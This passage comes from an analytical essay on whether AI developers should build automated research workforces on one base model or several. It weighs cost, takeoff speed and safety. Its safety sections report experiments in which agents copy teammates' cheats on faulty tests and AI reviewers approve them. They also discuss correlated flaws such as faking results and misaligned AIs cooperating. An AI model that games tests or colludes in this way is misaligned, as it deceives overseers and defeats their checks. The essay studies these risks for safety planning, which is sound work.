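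A research workforce would lose some diversity in this process, because each training question goes to one specialist and the student never learns from two specialists that disagree about the same problem. The developer ends up with one set of weights to copy. It could keep running the specialists alongside the combined model without further training, but they differ mainly in subject, so a mathematics expert and a coding expert may have no useful disagreement about why a training run failed.

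The method also works better with a single base. Fine-tunes of one base usually stay in the same valley of the loss landscape, so averaging their weights gives a model that works. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a plain average of the specialists, with no further training, scored as well as the base model did after 200 rounds of distillation. Separately pretrained bases usually lie in different valleys, so averaging them fails. Distillation could still combine them, but the version Liang and colleagues used requires all the models to share an architecture and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

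Even fine-tunes become harder to combine as they diverge. Liang and colleagues compared the starting model's 32 most likely next tokens with each specialist's. The lists overlapped by 86% for the image specialist and 69% for the general reasoning specialist. Other studies, whose specialists stayed closer to their starting point, found that simple averaging recovers most of the gain. In Liang and colleagues' study, averaging recovered only 24%, and the best earlier distillation method recovered 80%. A developer that plans to merge its fine-tunes into one product therefore has a reason to keep them similar, even though differences among them could help a research workforce.

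DeepSeek, however, pretrained both a large base model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash, so that customers could choose a cheaper option. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the parameters used for each token. Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each of 33 trillion tokens, and Flash uses 13 billion on each of 32 trillion, so Flash took about a quarter as much compute. DeepSeek reports that Flash can match Pro on reasoning tasks if it generates more tokens before answering, though it falls behind on the hardest agent tasks. Competition for customers can thus give a developer a second base that its research workforce can use with almost no extra pretraining. The two models share a design and probably most of their data, so they may not add much variety.

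### Would competition reward specialization?

Sutskever expects competition to make AI systems more different from one another. "Competition loves specialization," he told Patel, citing markets and evolution. One company's AI might become much better at some complicated area of business, and another's at litigation. Each company would have put so much compute into its field, and gained so much experience there, that rivals would prefer to look for another. Patel objected that the first company to build an AI with a human's ability to learn could assign an instance of it to every job in the economy. Sutskever called the argument valid but had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

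Sutskever's forecast could hold even if every company had just one base model. He imagines different companies' systems diverging because of what they learn on the job, after pretraining. In the same interview, he describes reasons for base models to stay alike. Companies like to scale up a known recipe because it is a low-risk investment, and when one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar. He thinks their technical approaches will probably converge eventually.

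Sutskever also suggests that competition among agents could produce variety. Agents that can see what the others are working on have a reason to try something else. This doesn't require a second base model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's Claude agents could see one another's results and converged anyway, but they were working as a team, so they had less reason to differ.

Customers already combine models from several developers. Sakana AI sells a system that directs other companies' models, and Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, thanks both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents for help with a paper on economics. Customers pay only for use, so they can add a second base model without paying to train it. Their purchases show that some people value variety when it is cheap, but this is little evidence of whether a frontier developer should pay to create that variety itself. A frontier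 developer that used a rival's model instead would also have to show the rival its unpublished work.

### Why AIs might all end up alike

AI safety researchers have argued since 2020 that advanced AIs will probably resemble one another, whether takeoff is fast or slow. The argument is mostly economic. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it, so its owner can run many copies, and fine-tuning the model for another job costs much less than training a new one. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license the model than to build a competitor. A rival that builds one anyway, such as a government unwilling to depend on a foreign model, will probably copy a recipe that has already worked, because a failed training run costs so much. The first model then helps design its successors or becomes their starting point, and they inherit its characteristics. Smaller and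 more adventurous developers will eventually be able to afford a model like the first one, but by then the leaders will be well ahead.

The prediction about imitation has held up well. For example, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Xiaomi all adopted much the same way of combining specialists. The cost comparison is now weaker, at least for a research workforce. Based on the earlier figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, final training runs and AI-driven research take similar shares of R&D compute, and running the AI researchers may soon take more compute than training them.

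Licensing explains why most organizations won't have their own base, but not how many a frontier developer should train. Critics of the argument also point out that AIs built with the same algorithms can still differ in their fine-tuning data. On that view, the economic pressures lead to one base with many different fine-tunes. (Whether those fine-tunes would all be equally safe is a separate question.)

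If each model helps to build the next, a developer might also lose variety between two base models that it trains separately. An AI workforce that writes the data filters, practice problems and graders for both could give them the same blind spots. The developer would have to keep some of that work separate to preserve the variety.

### What a fast takeoff adds

A short lead could become very valuable in a fast takeoff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei's argument that AI systems will help make smarter ones, so that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. The size of the lead depends on how quickly software improves. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer that falls 2.5 months behind has an efficiency gap of about 1.5 times. If efficiency doubles every month, the same delay creates a gap of 5.7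 times.

If two bases split one pretraining budget and cause no delay, the loss of capability is the same at either rate of progress, but better algorithms make up for it in one month at the faster rate and 4.6 months at the slower one. A fast takeoff therefore makes a second base a much greater disadvantage only if training it delays other work, or if the early loss of capability slows the research that produces later models.

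Training from scratch does take time. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines how this would affect a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, without needing more chips. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The developer can halve the training time by using one further doubling to shorten the run instead of making the model smarter. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

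That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modeled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all AI research while a training run still lasts 100 days. In the model, capabilities eventually become infinite, which stands for whatever limit they would really reach. Retraining about tripled the time to reach that point, for example from 5 months to 16, and about doubled it with 30-day runs. Forethought calls the work a rough note, and concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter by then or most of the gains need no retraining.

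Forethought assumed that training the first such model would take 10²⁹ operations, about a thousand times the upper limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier cost estimate would occupy 52,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Ten times as many chips could finish it in nine days if the work divides well, as Forethought also assumes. The delay from retraining could therefore be considerably shorter than in the model with a sudden start.

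Forethought considered only one base at a time, but its two-step cycle shows how much a second one would slow development. Suppose it takes 12 months to improve the software and then 3 months to train a new base on all the available training chips. Training two bases on those chips takes 6 months, so the cycle grows from 15 months to 18, or 20% longer. Now suppose that AI makes the software step ten times faster but doesn't speed up training. The cycle lasts 4.2 months with one base and 7.2 with two, which is 71% longer. If training also becomes ten times faster, the second base again makes the cycle 20% longer. The delay almost disappears if the developer has enough spare chips to train both bases at full speed at once, but it then runs fewer experiments.

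A fast takeoff also shortens the useful life of each base model. If the next generation replaces a second base after three months instead of a year, the developer has only a quarter of the time to recover its cost through research.

Forethought notes that better post-training and more efficient ways of running models might allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining. The AI workforce would then improve mostly through new fine-tunes of the bases the developer already had. A developer that expects such a takeoff and wants two bases would need to train the second one beforehand.

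### Duplicated work in a very large workforce

More researchers don't speed up research in proportion to their number, because some of them do the same work. Whitfill and Wu use a common way to represent this. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

θA^φ F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ allows ideas to become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. F combines compute and labor so that doubling both doubles F. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that more of the extra effort goes to waste. If N agents each have a fixed amount of compute for experiments, their output grows as N^λ.

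With λ at 0.40, near the pessimistic end of the values people use in debates about takeoff, 100,000 agents produce 100 times as much as one agent. If more varied agents raised λ to 0.45, they would produce 178 times as much, enough to make up for a 44% loss in each agent's productivity. The increase could make up for a 72% loss if a less productive agent counts as a fraction of an agent, because output falls by a smaller percentage than the number of agents.

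However, a second base is unlikely to raise λ that much. Imagine the best case, in which agents on one base never duplicate the work of agents on the other. Each half of the workforce produces (N/2)^λ, so together they produce

2(N/2)^λ = 2^(1−λ) N^λ.

With λ at 0.40, output is 1.52 times as high as with one base. To reach 1.8 times, the developer would need three bases with no overlap at all. Two could manage it only if their different ideas also made each other more productive. The best case for other values of λ is:

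| λ | Largest gain from a second base | Loss of productivity that this would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 7% |

Two fine-tunes of one base would have the same upper limit, as would two groups of copies with different assignments, so the important difference is how close each comes to that limit. Nobody has measured how λ depends on the number of bases or fine-tunes.

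Researchers don't know λ very well either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that in data on the whole economy, duplicated effort is hard to distinguish from ideas becoming harder to find, since either would slow progress as the number of researchers grows. It also suggests that λ may fall as the workforce grows, because the agents can take on the most easily divided tasks first. If so, a fast takeoff would increase the possible gain from variety as it increases the number of agents.

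Even the formula N^λ may be too optimistic about large workforces, because it implies that progress could reach any speed with enough agents. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the speed of progress has a ceiling at any given time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and agents need methods for dividing the work and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. If this technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or research speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate.

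Variety could raise this ceiling if agents with different habits can more easily make plans that don't overlap. Trammell calls the current lack of variety "a severe limitation". The biases of one model's instances are highly correlated, and he suggests that even a hundred copies of Einstein could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working alongside Bohr. But he expects the remedy to come from fine-tuning and from models that keep learning on the job, and doesn't mention separate base models. With enough investment, he thinks, AI teams should eventually become more cognitively diverse than human ones.

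Identical weights can also make coordination easier. Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Two bases could also exchange code and logs, but each might find the other's notes slightly harder to use. A second base could reduce duplicated work but worsen coordination enough to leave the ceiling unchanged.

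Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. A developer could run the same test with copies, fine-tunes and models from two bases, and estimate λ for each. It could do this with models it already has before committing to another pretraining run.

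### When does each force win?

A second base has to prevent enough duplicated work to repay what it costs in research speed. The previous section estimated that cost for several ways of paying. The table shows how much of the best-case gain a second base would have to deliver to break even, if research output falls by the same percentage as progress slows:

| How the developer pays | Slowdown | Share of best-case gain needed if λ is 0.4 | If λ is 0.7 |
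|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experiments, same training recipe | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Fewer experiments, partly new recipe | 10% | 22% | 48% |
| One pretraining budget for both, shorter lag | 23% | 58% | Cannot break even |
| One pretraining budget for both, longer lag | 38% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

The earlier error correlations, 0.8 within a base and 0.6 between bases, give a very rough estimate of the share of the best-case gain that a real second base might deliver. About a quarter of the correlation within a base is specific to that base, so if duplicated research follows the same pattern, a second base would deliver about a quarter of the gain. That is enough in both of the first two rows when λ is 0.4, but only just enough in the first row when λ is 0.7. Mistakes on test questions are a poor substitute for measurements of repeated research, however, and a plain rerun of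 the same recipe would probably deliver less than a quarter. Fine-tuning and assigned directions could also prevent much of the duplication first, leaving less for a second base to prevent.

Giving up experiments would slow progress by an uncertain amount too. The 5% figure comes from a formula that assumes labor can partly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily it can, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one, labor replaces compute easily, so a second base would slow progress by less than 5%. In the other, which is based on how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company can run, more labor hardly helps. Losing a tenth of the experiments could then slow progress by about a tenth, and a plain rerun would need almost a quarter of the best-case gain to offset that when λ is 0.4.

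Competition favors one base model when a developer has to divide a limited pretraining budget, as Google did, or when it is level with a rival and expects the race to be over within months. A developer spends the compute for a second base up front but benefits only as research goes on. It can wait for that benefit if it has a comfortable lead or if a training run is a small part of its compute spending. The case for a second base is stronger still if the developer has a very large workforce that keeps repeating itself despite different fine-tuning and assignments.

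A fast takeoff favors a single base model most if it begins suddenly, while training runs are still long. If it begins gradually and training runs get shorter along the way, the growing workforce could make a second base more worthwhile than it is today. A developer can't be sure in advance which kind of takeoff it will face. Training a second base early protects the developer against a sudden start, but that base may soon be out of date.

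## Is a workforce built on one base model safer or more dangerous?

If all the workers and reviewers in a workforce are built on one base model, they all share any dangerous flaw in it. Adding a second base model makes it more likely that some of them have such a flaw, but less likely that all of them do. Whether this makes the workforce safer depends mostly on whether the sound models would stop the flawed ones from doing serious harm.

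### One chance of a flaw or two

Suppose each base model has a probability p of a serious flaw that testing missed, such as a tendency to fake results, and that the correlation between the two bases' flaws is ρ. Both are flawed with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each of two base models has a 10% chance of being flawed (p) and the correlation between their flaws (ρ) is 0.6, the chance that both are flawed is 6.4%. The chance that at least one is flawed is 2p minus that figure, or 13.6%. A developer with one base model has a 10% chance of a flaw, which would then affect the whole workforce.

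The 13.6% chance that at least one base is flawed matters for harm that a few agents could do before anyone reacted, such as leaking secret research. The 6.4% chance that both are flawed matters for harm that a sound reviewer could stop, such as a false result, if agents on the other base always check it. For harm that grows in proportion to the number of flawed workers, such as a steady supply of careless experiments, a second base doesn't change the expected amount. Half the workforce is flawed 7.2% of the time and all of it 6.4% of the time, so the expected share of flawed workers is still 10%.

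Real cases will often fall in between. If agents on the sound base prevent the harm with probability c when only the other base is flawed, the total risk is

6.4% + 7.2% × (1 − c).

This equals the single-base risk of 10% when c is one half, and the break-even point stays at one half for any p and any ρ below 1. So a second base makes the workforce safer if a sound base would stop a flawed one more than half the time. The correlation affects only the size of the difference.

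This calculation leaves out the best argument for a single base, which is that the developer has only one system to study and align. Every test and repair covers the whole workforce. If the same safety staff divided their time between two bases, each base would be more likely to have a flaw they missed. Even if a sound base always stopped a flawed one, an increase in each base's risk from 10% to 15% would cancel the benefit. If the sound base succeeded only three times in four, an increase to 12% would cancel it.

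The correlation of 0.6 comes from mistakes on test questions, and serious flaws may be more or less correlated than that. If both bases learned to cheat from the same badly designed grader, they would nearly always share the flaw. If flaws came from accidents in individual training runs, they could be almost independent. Both bases would then be flawed only 1% of the time, but at least one would be flawed 19% of the time.

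### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Agents built on a second base model can stop a flawed one only if they recognize the problem. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to those of nine judge models. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. Their marks correlated with this similarity at 0.84 on average.

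Part of this correlation reflects real accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity explained about 12–42% of the remaining variation in marks. The effect was generally weaker for larger judges. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% vs. 41%).

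A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so a mistake it would also have made looks correct. This bias extended to similar models outside the judge's own family, so a reviewer built on a different base model may still have it. To find out, a developer would have to measure how similar the two models' mistakes are on the work in question.

Differences between models can also help with training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones in 12 pairs, and the strong model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. If weaker, trusted models are used to help align stronger ones, a stronger model might therefore gain more from a supervisor with a different base than from an older model in its own family.

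Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the broader danger "monoculture collapse". A single hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can make every agent fail at once and in the same way. The people in charge then see several confident reviewers reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

The formula for two flawed bases also shows that agreement between agents can be weak evidence that they are right. If two agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1.2% when their errors are independent, 6.9% when their errors correlate at 0.6, and 8.5% at 0.8. If they always answer alike, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agent, so their agreement adds no evidence.

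Gradient Institute's main evidence is the finding by Kim and colleagues that models share many of their mistakes. That finding comes from test questions, not working teams of agents, and it also applies to models from different developers. It therefore supports the worry about shared mistakes but gives reason to doubt that adding a second base model would fix them. Gradient Institute recommends more varied base models, human review and rule-based checks, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous questions as a warning sign. Rule-based checks use no base model, and where they are possible they should cost far less than another pretraining run.

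### When every copy makes the same choice

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. This is one reason Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own judgment.

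Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Their advice concerns users with different intentions, but it also applies to a research workforce. Suppose 100,000 copies must each decide whether to skip a safety check, and skipping it causes an accident one time in 10,000. A copy that considers only its own case may skip the check because the risk is tiny, but if all the copies reason this way and skip it, the developer should expect ten accidents.

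Copies can make the same choice even when they are trying not to. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small experiment from November 2026, 40 copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 picked 37. When the instructions asked for a number that few of the others would choose, 18 of the 40 picked 60. Most had looked for something random in their surroundings to base the choice on, but all had found the same session identifier. Once each copy had something private to use, such as its own random token, their choices spread out about as well as dice rolls.

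Private randomness takes very little compute and stops copies from all choosing the same file or experiment. It wouldn't help with a flaw in their judgment, because copies that all consider faked data acceptable would still fake data, only in different ways.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it.

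Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

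All the networks ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so they can't show whether mixing base models would have slowed the spread. But Vaid also showed accepted cheats to other models, one model at a time. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Different base models can evidently share this weakness, so a mixture would help only if at least one of its models resisted.

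On the problem where cheating spread, its share grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round. If half the agents had run on a model that never copied cheating, each cheater would have had about half as many neighbors likely to follow it. The factor would have fallen to about 0.7, and cheating would have tended to die out. This estimate is crude, partly because some agents cheated before any neighbor had.

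A developer that knew which model resisted would do better to use it for the whole workforce. A developer that doesn't know can mix models to limit the risk of choosing the wrong one. Which model resists may also change from one setting to another. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In one experiment, a gpt-5.6-luna reviewer checked the work of gpt-5.6-luna agents and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each of 172 workers then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated anyway. Unlike the shared mistakes in Goel and colleagues' study, cheating was a flaw that the model could recognize in others' work and still show in its own. A reviewer with a different base model could hardly have caught more cheats, and catching them did not stop cheating from spreading.

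The timing of the warning made a larger difference. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that the system had not labeled as accepted, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. The same model ran the agents and wrote these warnings, so a useful warning doesn't have to come from a second base model. A model that reliably reports faulty tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did here, might still give warnings earlier or more often.

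### Do AIs built alike have the same goals?

Cheating on a test is easy to define and detect. The more serious worry is misalignment, where an AI's goals don't match what its developers intended. The 2020 argument that advanced AIs will probably resemble one another also leads to the prediction that similar AIs will be aligned or misaligned together.

On this view, aligned AIs would rarely have to compete or bargain with misaligned ones, because the two kinds would seldom exist at the same time. But the first advanced system would have to be sound, since later ones would probably inherit its faults. Similar AIs should also cooperate more easily, which would reduce conflict between them if they were aligned but make a misaligned workforce more dangerous. People would also be less likely to get an early warning from an aligned AI that exposed a misaligned one.

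A critic of the argument replied that building AIs with the same algorithms doesn't give them the same alignment, because alignment depends a great deal on fine-tuning, and developers will fine-tune AIs differently for different tasks, as they were already doing with GPT-3. The critic also expected AIs to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to align all of them. If that work failed, the critic saw no reason why misaligned AIs should all have the same goals. The critic added that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, since people are very similar and often fail to cooperate. Many early warnings wouldn't depend on diversity either, because people could find a misaligned system themselves, or its incompetence could expose it.

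The reply to the critic was that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. A base model needs some fine-tuning to become a general system that can do almost any task. After that, a prompt or further training for a particular job mostly directs the system to an ability it already has, and doesn't change its ultimate goals. Developers will vary the training for particular jobs, but the general training will be much the same. When the critic asked whether this was already true of GPT-3, the reply was that it probably required a model with fairly coherent goals of its own, and that this was very uncertain.

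If that answer is right, a second base made with the same recipe adds little safety. The correlation between the two bases' flaws would be close to 1, so the chance that both are flawed would be close to the 10% chance that a single base is. Some evidence suggests that even rival companies' models are aligned in similar ways. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, by an OpenAI author, reports that ChatGPT and Claude gave answers that were "more similar than different" in informal tests. But models that state similar values can still behave very differently, as Claude and OpenAI's models did in Vaid's experiments when they could pass a test only by cheating.

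### Are specialist fine-tunes equally safe?

If training a model for a particular job doesn't change its goals, the mathematics, coding and reviewing specialists made from one base model will either all have sound goals or all have flawed ones, so they are little safer than copies of a single model. If specialist training can change a model's goals, one specialist could go wrong while another stayed sound enough to report it.

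Anthropic's experience gives the critic some support. Askell and colleagues write that training even a fairly narrow behavior into Claude often has broad effects on how it understands itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Vaid also cites several studies in which models that learned to exploit faulty grading on some tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. A coding specialist trained with poor tests could therefore become less trustworthy in general.

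How much specialists' flaws overlap depends on when the flaws arise. Suppose again that each specialist has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Some of this risk comes from the training that all the specialists share, including pretraining, and the rest comes independently from each one's own training. The table compares two specialists with the earlier examples:

| Workforce | Both groups flawed | At least one group flawed |
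|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Two specialists, 8% risk from shared training | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Two bases, flaws correlated at 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| Two specialists, 2% risk from shared training | 2.7% | 17.3% |

If most flaws come from specialist training, two fine-tunes of one base can fail more independently than the two bases in the example. But each added specialist then brings another chance of a flaw, as each added base does. With ten specialists, the chance that at least one is flawed is 26% when shared training accounts for 8 percentage points of each specialist's risk, and 58% when it accounts for only 2.

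These extra chances matter most to developers that train specialists and then combine them into one model. If one specialist passes a flaw to the combined model, the whole workforce has it, and no specialist without the flaw is left to detect it. The flaw may not transfer, since each specialist teaches only its own field, but the developer would need to test every specialist before combining them and then test the finished model.

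A developer can't assume that alignment work on its main model covers its specialized models. Claude's constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models and says that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. An internal research model could well be one of these.

One way to look for differences between specialists is to compare the values they express. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares Claude models this way, using 300,000 real conversations. The method reduces thousands of values to four scales, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigor, and measures where each model falls on them. Anthropic says its models differ in character training and many other fine-tuning decisions, and it hopes eventually to trace differences in values to differences in training.

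Comparing several specialists from the same base would be a cleaner test of the dispute than comparing successive Claude models, which may also have different bases. If the specialists' values stayed similar despite very different training, that would support the view that job training changes little. But a flaw that appears only when a model is under pressure to pass a test might never affect the values it expresses in ordinary conversations, so the developer would also have to test the specialists at work and in teams.
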